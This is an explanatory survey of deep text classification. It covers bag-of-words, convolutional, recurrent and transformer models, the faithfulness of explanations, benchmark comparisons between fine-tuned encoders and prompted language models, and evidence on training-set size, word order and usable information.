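# Why deep text classifiers do better on some datasets than others, and what they have learned

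## What is a deep text classifier, and what would explain it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels from a fixed set to a text. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news stories, support tickets or insurance claims. Older classifiers relied on features that people designed, chiefly word counts. Since the 2010s most research has turned to deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples both how to represent a text as numbers and how to predict a label from those numbers. Deep networks often score higher, but their advantage varies greatly from one dataset to the next.

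Minaee, Kalchbrenner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Text Classification*, reviewed more than 150 deep models and listed three questions they considered open: why one model beats another on one dataset but loses to it on others, what exactly deep models have learned, and what the smallest network is that reaches a given accuracy on a given dataset. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Text Classification*, repeated the first two almost word for word and added that "we cannot accurately explain why the model improves performance."

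The question about the smallest network is relevant to the other two. If a small network that ignores word order matches a large one on some dataset, a high score on that dataset is no evidence that the large network uses word order.

Most of the evidence comes from a few basic tasks. In topic classification, the label is what a text is about, such as "customer support" or "ease of use" for a product review (an example from Minaee and colleagues). In sentiment analysis, the label is the writer's opinion, given as positive or negative or as a rating, such as one to five stars. In natural language inference, the classifier takes two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). If the first text is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", then "A man is making music" is entailment, "The stage is empty"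 is contradiction, and "The man is famous" is neutral. A single word can be enough to identify a topic, but inference is supposed to require comparing the two texts.

### One review, four models

*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) pairs the short review "it was not bad, it was actually quite good" with "it was not good, it was actually quite bad", which has exactly the same words but the opposite meaning.

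The simplest classifier represents the review as a bag of words, a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, holding that word's count. Here "it" and "was" get a 2, five other words get a 1, and the rest get a 0. (Many systems reweight the counts by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the collection.) A linear model then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the products. If "good" has the weight +2, "bad" has −2 and the rest have 0, our review scores 0, and so does its opposite. No choice of weights can distinguish the two, because their vectors are identical. The model keeps which words occur and how often, but loses their order. That may be enough for a topic task. Adding word pairs to the vocabulary gives "not bad" an entry of its own, but the vocabulary becomes enormous, and learning a weight for "quite good"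 doesn't help the model with "very good".

A convolutional network gets local order back more cheaply. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, built the version that Li and colleagues found to be the most cited deep text classifier. It starts by replacing each word with a vector of 300 numbers from word2vec, a collection of word vectors that its makers trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words that turn up in similar contexts have similar vectors, so what the network learns about "quite good" carries over to "very good". A filter then slides along the text. At each position it computes

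c = f(w · x + b)

where x is the vectors of the words in the window, joined end to end, w and b are learned weights, and f is a non-linear function. Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each width. On our nine-word review a three-word filter produces seven values, one of them for "was not bad", and the network keeps only the largest. So 300 filters yield 300 numbers, however long the text is, and a last layer turns these into a probability for each label.

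A filter that responds strongly to "not bad" now separates the review from its opposite. But Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, pointed out that taking the maximum hides whether a feature occurred once or several times, and the order in which features occurred. Their own network recovers some of both by keeping the k largest values in their original order. A filter also covers only the words in its window, so if "not" stands ten words before "bad", none of Kim's filters covers both.

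In word2vec, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same slots in a sentence. This makes the word vectors an awkward starting point for sentiment analysis. When Kim adjusted the vectors by training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" became "terrible".

Recurrent networks read a text word by word instead of through a window, updating a state vector at every step. Learned gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, ran one such network from left to right and another from right to left, then joined their two states at each word into a vector of 100 numbers. In principle, the vector at "bad" can therefore reflect a "not" at any distance, but Minaee and colleagues note that recurrent networks have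 trouble retaining distant words in practice. The network also cannot tell rare words apart, because Yang and colleagues replaced every word that appeared five times or fewer with a single "unknown" symbol.

The network still has to reduce nine vectors to one, which it does using attention. It gives each word an attention weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. For a longer review, it does the same over sentences. A word with a weight near 0 adds almost nothing to the average, but it may still affect the result because the recurrent states have already mixed it into its neighbours' vectors.

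The fourth model is a fine-tuned transformer encoder. An encoder is the part of a network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one for classification, *BERT*. They first trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of these, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains all the parameters further on labelled examples of one task.

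BERT takes our review as a sequence of tokens with a special classification marker in front. The network adds a learned position vector to each token's vector to preserve word order, because a weighted average alone is the same in any order. Each layer (the smaller version has twelve) then computes a new vector for every position from attention-weighted averages over all positions, both left and right. A pair of texts goes in as one sequence with a separator between them, so the same design also works for inference. The classifier uses only the final vector at the front marker, which has 768 numbers. For a task with two labels, the new output layer needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million parameters already in the encoder.

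We can infer little from BERT's design about what information it loses. Everything it uses to classify a text must pass through a vector of 768 numbers, which Devlin and colleagues warn isn't a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. But nothing in the architecture forces the network to drop word order or the link between "not" and "bad", so anything it drops is a result of training. Without running a bag-of-words model, we can list many things it can't have learned. The same list for a fine-tuned transformer is nearly empty, so finding out what it has learned takes experiments.

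All four of these models learn their task from labelled examples. A prompted language model instead relies on a user to supply the text, the label names and perhaps a definition of each, and to ask for a choice. Its parameters don't change, and it has no information about how the annotators applied the labels beyond any written definitions. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the prediction methods of published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. They attributed its shortfall on 18 of the other 34 mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't state. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label according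 to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

That diagnosis is partly a judgement, because a language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them. Stating the conventions in the prompt also raised scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for fully optimised questions. However, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports results consistent with the diagnosis. Prompting mostly equalled or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment but mostly trailed it on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Fine-tuned classifiers also remain in use because they cost less. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that prompting costs up to a hundred times as much as using a specialised encoder.

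A fine-tuned classifier probably learns some of its annotators' habits. Learning these habits raises its score on test data from the same dataset, whether they belong to the task or are quirks of that dataset.

### Three things to explain

An explanation of a text classifier can give the reasons for one prediction, describe what the model's representations contain or compute in general, or identify the cause of a difference in score between two models. A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for a token or a text. Answering the surveys' question about what models have learned requires the second kind of explanation, and answering their question about winning and losing requires the third.

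The attention paper by Yang and colleagues offers something on each. For single reviews, they coloured the words by attention weight, and words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stood out. For the model in general, they plotted the weights of "good" across the whole test set and found that they were low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights of "bad" did the reverse. For the score, they compared their network with an otherwise identical one that gives every word the same weight. Their network scored 68.2% on Yelp reviews from 2013, and the other scored 67.0%.

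These findings mostly can't support one another. The same network without attention may depend on "delicious" just as heavily, so the colouring of that word doesn't explain the 1.2-point difference. That difference might arise because attention makes the network easier to train, in which case the weights needn't mark the words that decided any given prediction. The pattern for "good" describes a distribution over many reviews, and a single review can depart from it.

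Similarly, a researcher may train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a grammatical property from a network's vectors, but the network may not use that property when it assigns a label.

Differences in score are hard to explain even when everyone agrees on the facts. Kim tried a second set of word vectors, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia, and found that word2vec did far better. Kim couldn't tell whether the difference came from word2vec's training method or from the 100 billion words of news it was trained on. Studying what the two sets of vectors encode wouldn't settle that, because somebody would have to train both methods on the same text and compare the results.

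### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of even a single prediction can be good in two different senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking explanation is a sign of a correct answer. The system would therefore score well on a test of whether explanations help users, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

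This mix-up can do real harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the model's reasons. They suggest that this may be the worst case. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model works wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

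What should a test use, then? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, usually unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method then fails if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if its explanations change when the input and output barely do.
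- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers can then delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, so the first assumption is false of software in general, and a test built on it may wrongly reject a method. The independence assumption fails for our nine-word review. In a model that treats "not bad" as praise, the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" precedes it, so no single score for "bad" can describe its effect.

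Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and a determined critic will find those inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

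## On which datasets do deep models beat simple ones?

Scores from different text classification papers often aren't comparable, even on the same dataset, because the papers may have divided it differently into training and test texts or dropped some of its labels. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) tried to compare bag-of-words models, models that read text in order and graph-based networks fairly. The paper's latest version covers methods published up to May 2026. They accepted a published score only if it came from the dataset's standard split, full training set, usual labels and usual measure. They filled gaps with their own runs, training each neural network five times from different random starting values and averaging the results.

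In five of the datasets, each text has exactly one label. MR consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The other four are labelled by topic: posts from 20 newsgroups (20ng), Reuters news stories in 8 or 52 categories (R8 and R52), and medical abstracts sorted by disease (ohsumed).

The simple model in the table below is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to keep the boundary between labels as far as possible from the training examples. Its features are TF-IDF scores for sequences of one to three words. The LSTM is a recurrent network that starts from pretrained word vectors. The last three columns give the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly.

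| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Mean length (words) | Trigram SVM | LSTM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 7,108 | 25 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| 20ng | 20 | 11,314 | 551 | 83.4 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| R52 | 52 | 6,532 | 126 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 96.2 |
| ohsumed | 23 | 3,357 | 285 | 69.3 | 51.1 | 71.5 |
| R8 | 8 | 5,485 | 119 | 97.2 | 96.1 | 98.0 |

BERT beats the SVM on all five datasets, by nine points on MR and by less than one on R8. On R8 the SVM already gets 97.2% of the test texts right, which leaves little room for improvement, and BERT gets about 18 more of the 2,189 right. BERT's lead is also small on ohsumed, about 90 of the 4,043 abstracts, even though the SVM gets almost a third of them wrong.

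The margin also depends on which models we compare. One of the SVMs adjusts its word weights by matching terms in the texts to the names of the labels. It scores 85.5% on 20ng and 97.9% on R8, which cuts BERT's lead to 1.7 and 0.1 points. BERT-base has little to offer on ohsumed, but that isn't true of all deep models. DeBERTa-base, a later encoder of the same general kind, scores 75.9% there.

The LSTM, also a deep network that reads words in order, does badly. It ties with the SVM on MR and scores lower on every other dataset, by 18 points on ohsumed. Galke and Scherp (2021) introduced a much simpler neural network, WideMLP, in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*. It passes a bag of words through one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and it beats the LSTM by 8 points on 20ng and 13 on ohsumed. A convolutional network with pretrained word vectors scores somewhat higher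 than the LSTM on these two datasets but lower than WideMLP. Convolutional networks do have an advantage on MR, where the best one reaches 81.5%.

Depth and access to word order are therefore not enough to beat word counts at classifying topics. BERT differs from the LSTM in its architecture, its size and the amount of text it was pretrained on, so we can't tell from these scores which of those made the difference.

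### Sentiment, topics and long lists of labels

Other datasets allow several labels per text. For these, Scherp and colleagues computed an F1 score for each text and averaged the scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model assigned). BERT-base beats a WideMLP with TF-IDF weighting by 3 to 7 points on five of the seven datasets.

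The other two datasets are the extremes. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments with 28 possible labels, mostly emotions, and BERT leads 54.2 to 40.1. EconBiz contains economics papers with 5,661 possible subject labels, and BERT trails 42.1 to 45.4, although it was trained on almost a million papers.

Scherp and colleagues assume that bag-of-words models do poorly on MR and GoEmotions because word order matters for sentiment. They think a model trained from scratch may capture EconBiz's long tail of rare labels more easily than a pretrained one. Their comparison doesn't test either idea. MR differs from 20ng in length, number of labels and source as well as task, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

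Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with these explanations. Web of Science is a collection of scientific papers sorted by field, so classifying them depends heavily on topic. BERT reaches a micro-F1 of 86.2 there and the better version of WideMLP 73.4, a wider gap than on MR. (Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all texts and labels, so common labels affect it most.) BERT's advantage on this dataset probably doesn't come from the sort of word order that separates "not bad" from "not good".

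Macro-F1 scores are evidence against the long-tail explanation, because macro-F1 averages over labels and so counts rare and common ones equally. On a set of New York Times articles with 166 labels, BERT leads WideMLP by 4.5 points in micro-F1 and 11.5 in macro-F1. On a Reuters collection with 103 labels, it leads by 5.9 and 14.6 points. BERT therefore seems to gain most on the rare labels in these two datasets. This may reverse when there are thousands of them, but nobody has shown that it does.

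The EconBiz result may have more mundane explanations. T5-base, another pretrained transformer, scores 45.6 there, level with WideMLP, so pretraining itself can't be the obstacle. The training settings also differed, with WideMLP going through the training data 100 times and BERT at most 15 times. A multi-label network assigns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, which Scherp and colleagues set at 0.5 for BERT and 0.2 for T5. A threshold of 0.5 may be too strict for labels that are rare in the training data. WideMLP is also sensitive to its settings, and its score falls from 45.4 to 23.2 without TF-IDF weighting.

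### How small a network is enough?

We have only a few network sizes with which to answer the surveys' question about the smallest network, because nobody in this comparison shrank a network step by step until its accuracy fell. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT trained to reproduce BERT's behaviour.

| Model | Parameters | MR | 20ng | ohsumed | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideMLP | 31 million | 76.7 | 83.3 | 64.0 | 97.3 |
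| DistilBERT | 66 million | 85.1 | 86.9 | 71.7 | 97.9 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 86.6 | 87.2 | 71.5 | 98.0 |
| BERT-large | about 3 times BERT-base | 88.2 | 85.8 | 72.7 | 98.0 |

An SVM on single words, which has no hidden layer, scores 97.5% on R8, so even WideMLP is larger than necessary to reach 97%. With the same TF-IDF weighting, that SVM matches or beats WideMLP on all five datasets except 20ng. Adding a second hidden layer to WideMLP doesn't help, and mostly hurts.

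DistilBERT is the smallest model in the table that reaches 85% on MR. It stays within about a third of a point of BERT-base on the three topical datasets and falls 1.5 points behind on MR. These results don't show that a network of 66 million parameters could do as well without a larger model, since DistilBERT learned from one.

BERT-large scores between one and two points higher than BERT-base on MR and ohsumed, no higher on R8, and more than a point lower on 20ng. On EconBiz it does much worse, scoring 33.6 against 42.1. Scherp and colleagues presume that BERT-base already has enough capacity for the single-label tasks, and they note reports that BERT-large is harder to fine-tune on small datasets. A slightly different learning rate changed DistilBERT's score on ohsumed by more than two points, which is larger than most of the differences between the encoders in the table.

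Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation these models need. Nearly all of WideMLP's 31 million parameters connect its vocabulary of word pieces to the hidden layer, and a given text uses only the connections for the word pieces it contains. Galke and Scherp found that WideMLP was on average about ten times faster than DistilBERT per pass through the training data. On MR, however, it took longer in total, because it needed far more passes and because transformers run quickly on 25-word sentences. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

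### Fine-tuned encoders against large language models

The prompted models in the survey are old. Given 16 examples of each label, GPT-3.5 scored 89.2% on MR, which was better than BERT-base, and 91.6% on R8, which was worse than the SVM. A more elaborate prompting method raised these scores to 92.4% and 98.8%, but it relied on an encoder to choose the examples and on a vote over several runs.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports a similar split between sentiment and topics with newer models. On long film reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 96.5, against 94.8 for the best fine-tuned encoder. On news topics, the encoder, which had trained on 120,000 labelled stories, won by 94.6 to 91.4. The two tied on a set of shorter sentiment texts, and the encoder led by 99.4 to 98.8 on Wikipedia categories.

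Fine-tuned encoders have lost most of their lead on sentiment and emotion to prompted models from the second half of 2026. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders fine-tuned on each of ten social-media datasets with systems given only a prompt. The datasets covered five languages and were reduced to four emotions. The three best prompted systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point below the encoders. The test sets were too small to rule out a true gap of four or five points, and on single datasets either side won by up to 22 points.

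Fine-tuning did much better only on GoEmotions, which had 24,802 training texts, while the other datasets had between 1,305 and 4,257. This is consistent with the idea that an encoder needs a lot of labelled text to outperform a current language model. However, GoEmotions also has a different labelling scheme from the others, and one dataset is weak evidence.

*NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested all three kinds of model on the same set of Nepali political tweets. In classifying them as negative, neutral or positive, the best TF-IDF model had a macro-F1 of 0.766, the best fine-tuned encoder 0.877, and Claude Opus 5.5, with no training examples, 0.896. The difference between the encoder and Claude wasn't significant. All three scores would be lower on ordinary tweets, because Baral and colleagues kept only sentences whose polarity both annotators agreed on.

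*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compares models on English Reddit posts from four mental-health forums. A large commercial model, prompted without task-specific training, reached an F1 of 0.846 on the anxiety class, and an encoder of 110 million parameters reached 0.831 after training on 29,558 posts. A prompted model can therefore do about as well as even an encoder trained on plenty of data.

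This does not hold for classification in general. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, small fine-tuned models clearly beat prompted models that were 100 to 6,000 times larger. Fine-tuning also did better on most of Šuppa and Kopčan's 46 test sets, which cover many more kinds of task. The prompted model Jev matched the published method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had trained on the dataset's own labels, and never on those with more than 300 possible labels. Its typical score was 87% of the published one when there were at most ten possible answers, but 61% when there were a hundred or more.

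Researchers can also fine-tune the large language model itself, but this looked unpromising in the survey. A fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 68.0% on ohsumed, below the SVM. Beating the best encoder took an ensemble of seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models, which scored 77.4% to the encoder's 75.9%.

Šuppa and Kopčan got a different result with a newer model. They took 13 tasks on which Jev trailed the published method and gave every approach the same 500 labelled training examples, plus a validation set. A fine-tuned encoder closed a median of 59% of the gap, while a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, closed 97%. Qwen was significantly better than the encoder on 9 of the 13 tasks and significantly worse on none. The larger model now seems to make better use of labelled examples, at least when there are a few hundred of them.

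### How many labelled examples does fine-tuning need?

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labelled examples a fine-tuned encoder needs to outperform the best prompted model. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on increasing numbers of examples, repeating each run 100 times, and compared the better of the two with prompted models including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.

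On four datasets labelled by topic, question type or user intent, 30 to 40 examples were enough to beat a prompt without examples. Sentiment, paraphrase and grammar tasks took about 350, and yes/no questions about a passage took 4,250. Beating a prompt that contained examples took 9,000 for sentiment, up from about 350.

These are averages, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples gives erratic results. Pecher and colleagues therefore also measured how many examples an encoder needs for a run one standard deviation below its average to beat a prompted run one standard deviation above average. For sentiment, it needed 900 instead of 350. They found that tasks with two labels need far more examples than tasks with many. But the number of labels may not be the cause, because all their two-label tasks involve judging sentiment, grammar or meaning, while all their many-label tasks involve identifying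 a topic or something close to it.

The labelled examples can come from a large language model instead of people. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), small models trained on texts written by a large model classified better than the large model itself. On average, 50 such texts were enough, and 100 to 150 made the result reliable in languages like English.

These break-even points have probably risen since. Pecher and colleagues needed 350 labelled sentences to beat a prompt on sentiment, while Baral and colleagues had 2,235 and only matched Claude Opus 5.5. The studies used different languages and texts, so we can't quantify the change. With only 224 training sentences, Baral and colleagues' encoder scored 0.833, well above the TF-IDF model trained on the full training set, so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain why the encoder failed to beat Claude.

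A training set can also have too few examples of a particular label even when its total size seems adequate. When Baral and colleagues switched to a five-point scale, Claude scored 0.838 and the best encoder 0.734. They attributed the gap to the scarcity of extreme labels. Of the 2,235 training sentences, both annotators had labeled only 14 strongly negative and 43 strongly positive.

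## Which properties of a dataset account for the difference?

One early explanation was the amount of training data. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) compared linear models with convolutional networks that read text character by character. The linear models used single words or n-grams, here sequences of one to five words. In the table below, "polarity" datasets have positive and negative labels, and "full" datasets have ratings from one to five stars. The last three columns give the percentage of test texts that the best model of each kind got wrong.

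| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Single words | N-grams | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 | 10.36 | 7.64 | 9.51 |
| Sogou News | 5 | 450,000 | 6.55 | 2.81 | 4.88 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 560,000 | 2.63 | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Yelp polarity | 2 | 560,000 | 6.34 | 4.36 | 4.88 |
| Yelp full | 5 | 650,000 | 40.14 | 43.74 | 37.95 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 1,400,000 | 28.96 | 31.49 | 28.80 |
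| Amazon full | 5 | 3,000,000 | 44.74 | 45.73 | 40.43 |
| Amazon polarity | 2 | 3,600,000 | 9.00 | 7.98 | 4.93 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that n-gram models remain strong up to several hundred thousand training texts, and that character networks start to do better only with several million. But n-gram models do better on one Yelp dataset and character networks on the other, although both datasets come from the same collection of reviews and are almost the same size. The two differ much more in their number of labels.

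The reversal also depends heavily on how well the linear model does with n-grams. Character networks beat the linear model with single words on all eight datasets, but n-grams do much better than single words on the four smallest datasets and worse on the next three.

To isolate the effect of dataset size, we need to compare the same models trained on smaller and larger portions of one dataset. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) makes this comparison on AG News with a bag-of-words model and a small transformer without pretraining. With 100 labelled articles, the bag-of-words model scored 63.6% and the transformer 49.5%. With 10,000, they scored 86.6% and 84.5%. More data therefore cut the transformer's deficit from about 14 points to 2, but the transformer remained behind.

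In the same experiment, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the four label names and a list of 2,000 common words, and it wrote starting weights for both networks. Starting from those weights, the networks reached 84.7% and 84.4% with only 100 articles. The transformer seems to do worse on small datasets mostly because it has to learn what the words mean from the labels. Pretraining can supply that knowledge too.

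This may be why training set size predicts BERT's lead over word counts so poorly. MR and R8 have training sets of similar size, yet BERT leads by nine points on MR and by less than one point on R8. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), a pretrained encoder's scores rose quickly as the training set grew from 50 texts and were already levelling off by 1,000.

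How much an extra training example helps also depends on the vocabulary. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) compares ten tasks that use the same algorithms on documents from one source. Accuracy rose faster with training size on tasks that had more strongly predictive words and fewer noisy ones. With one outlier excluded, every 100 additional noisy words was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 0.02 at 10,000 training texts. This is a correlation across nine tasks, so it is only suggestive.

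### Word order

Scherp and colleagues used word order to explain the results on the sentiment datasets. Researchers can test this explanation by scrambling texts. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) scrambled texts only at test time. They fine-tuned BERT and two related encoders on normal text from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They kept only the test examples that each model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Then they put the words of one sentence in each example into random order.

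Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, instead shuffled the words within every sentence of the pretraining text, which came from books and Wikipedia. They pretrained RoBERTa, an encoder much like BERT, on the shuffled text, then fine-tuned and tested it on normal text.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy after test-time shuffling | Accuracy, normal pretraining | Accuracy, shuffled pretraining |
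|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 75.7 | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 83.2 | 91.3 | about 91 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 89.1 | 86.1 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.0 | 93.8 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 89.4 | 92.5 | 89.1 |

A sixth task, CoLA, is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Test-time shuffling reduced accuracy on CoLA to 50.7%, because the models classified nearly every shuffled sentence as ungrammatical. On the other five tasks, at least three quarters of the correct predictions stayed correct after shuffling.

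Pham and colleagues found part of the mechanism for QNLI. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. Fifteen of these link similar words in the question and the passage, wherever the words appear. Disabling those 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. So the classifier relies heavily on similar words appearing in both the question and the passage, and shuffling doesn't change which words appear.

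The 16-point drop on SST-2 may overstate how much word order matters. A model trained only on normal sentences may do badly on scrambled ones simply because they are unfamiliar. Another experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests that word order matters little. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, they trained it to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped. This made the fine-tuned model 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to word order, but average accuracy rose by one point on RTE and by at most 0.14 points on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, and it fell by 0.3 points on SST-2.

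Sinha and colleagues' model scored 3.3 points lower on average when it was pretrained on text with shuffled word order. The drop was only five points on PAWS, a paraphrase task whose sentence pairs share most of their words, so that order should be essential. They concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together.

But their model could still learn about word order during fine-tuning. When they shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy on normal test sentences barely fell on QQP and QNLI but dropped noticeably on the other tasks, though it stayed above 80% on SST-2. Sentiment classifiers therefore seem to get some information from word order, but much less than from the words themselves.

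In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that the shuffled pretraining text still contained traces of order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together and in order. A network could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

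Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks. Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by about two points on two of them, but by 12 on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, and by 7 on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a model can't tell from the words alone who failed to convince whom. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve by simple cues. How much word order matters therefore depends on how a dataset was built as well as on its task.

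Later work suggests that insensitivity to order comes from the tasks and not from the encoders, though it doesn't repeat these classification experiments on current models. A model can represent word order even when it doesn't need order to choose a label. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling reduced the accuracy of two older multilingual encoders at predicting hidden words almost to zero. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two language models represent the same sentences. Giving one of them a paraphrase lowered the similarity score from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, and its effect grew towards the middle of the network.

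On some tasks, models based on word counts still achieve most of a deep classifier's score. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that flags unsafe content in Polish. A linear model using TF-IDF scores for words, word pairs and short character sequences reached a macro-F1 of 0.868, and a fine-tuned encoder reached 0.911. The encoder's lead was slightly smaller on a test set from another source, 0.496 to 0.462, although the paper claims that the encoder's real value is in handling unfamiliar text.

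### Measuring what a model can use

Accuracy on scrambled text is a crude measure of what word order is worth. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a better one. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains exactly as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A text classifier can't, so for the classifier the information might as well not be there. Xu and colleagues therefore defined information relative to a family of models V, such as all linear models on word counts or all fine-tuned versions of BERT:

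I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

Here X is the text and Y is the label. H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any model in the family can achieve, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label given the text. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the same quantity when the model receives an empty text and can use only the frequency of each label. The usable information, in bits, is H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

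Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels. Without the text, the best any model can do is to give each label a probability of 0.5, so H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is 1 bit. Now take three models, each of them the best in its family:

| Model | Probability of the correct label, on every text | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
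| Encoder trained on shuffled text | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Encoder trained on normal text | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Word order accounts for 0.93 − 0.77 = 0.16 bits of the encoder's 0.25-bit advantage over the bag of words. The other 0.09 must come from something else, such as having learned in pretraining that two words have similar meanings. These differences don't show up in accuracy, because all three models in the example give the correct label more than half the probability on every text and so score 100%.

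Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the measure to real datasets. Computing it requires fine-tuning a model twice, once with the texts and once with empty strings, followed by a calculation on held-out examples. To measure how much word order contributes, they shuffled the texts and repeated the procedure. This avoids the problem with Pham and colleagues' test, because the model is trained on shuffled text before being tested on it.

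On SNLI, a large inference dataset, normal text gave BERT an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits per example, depending on the label. Shuffled text gave it 0.98 to 1.22 bits, or 92% to 95% as much. So BERT gets very little information from word order even on an inference task.

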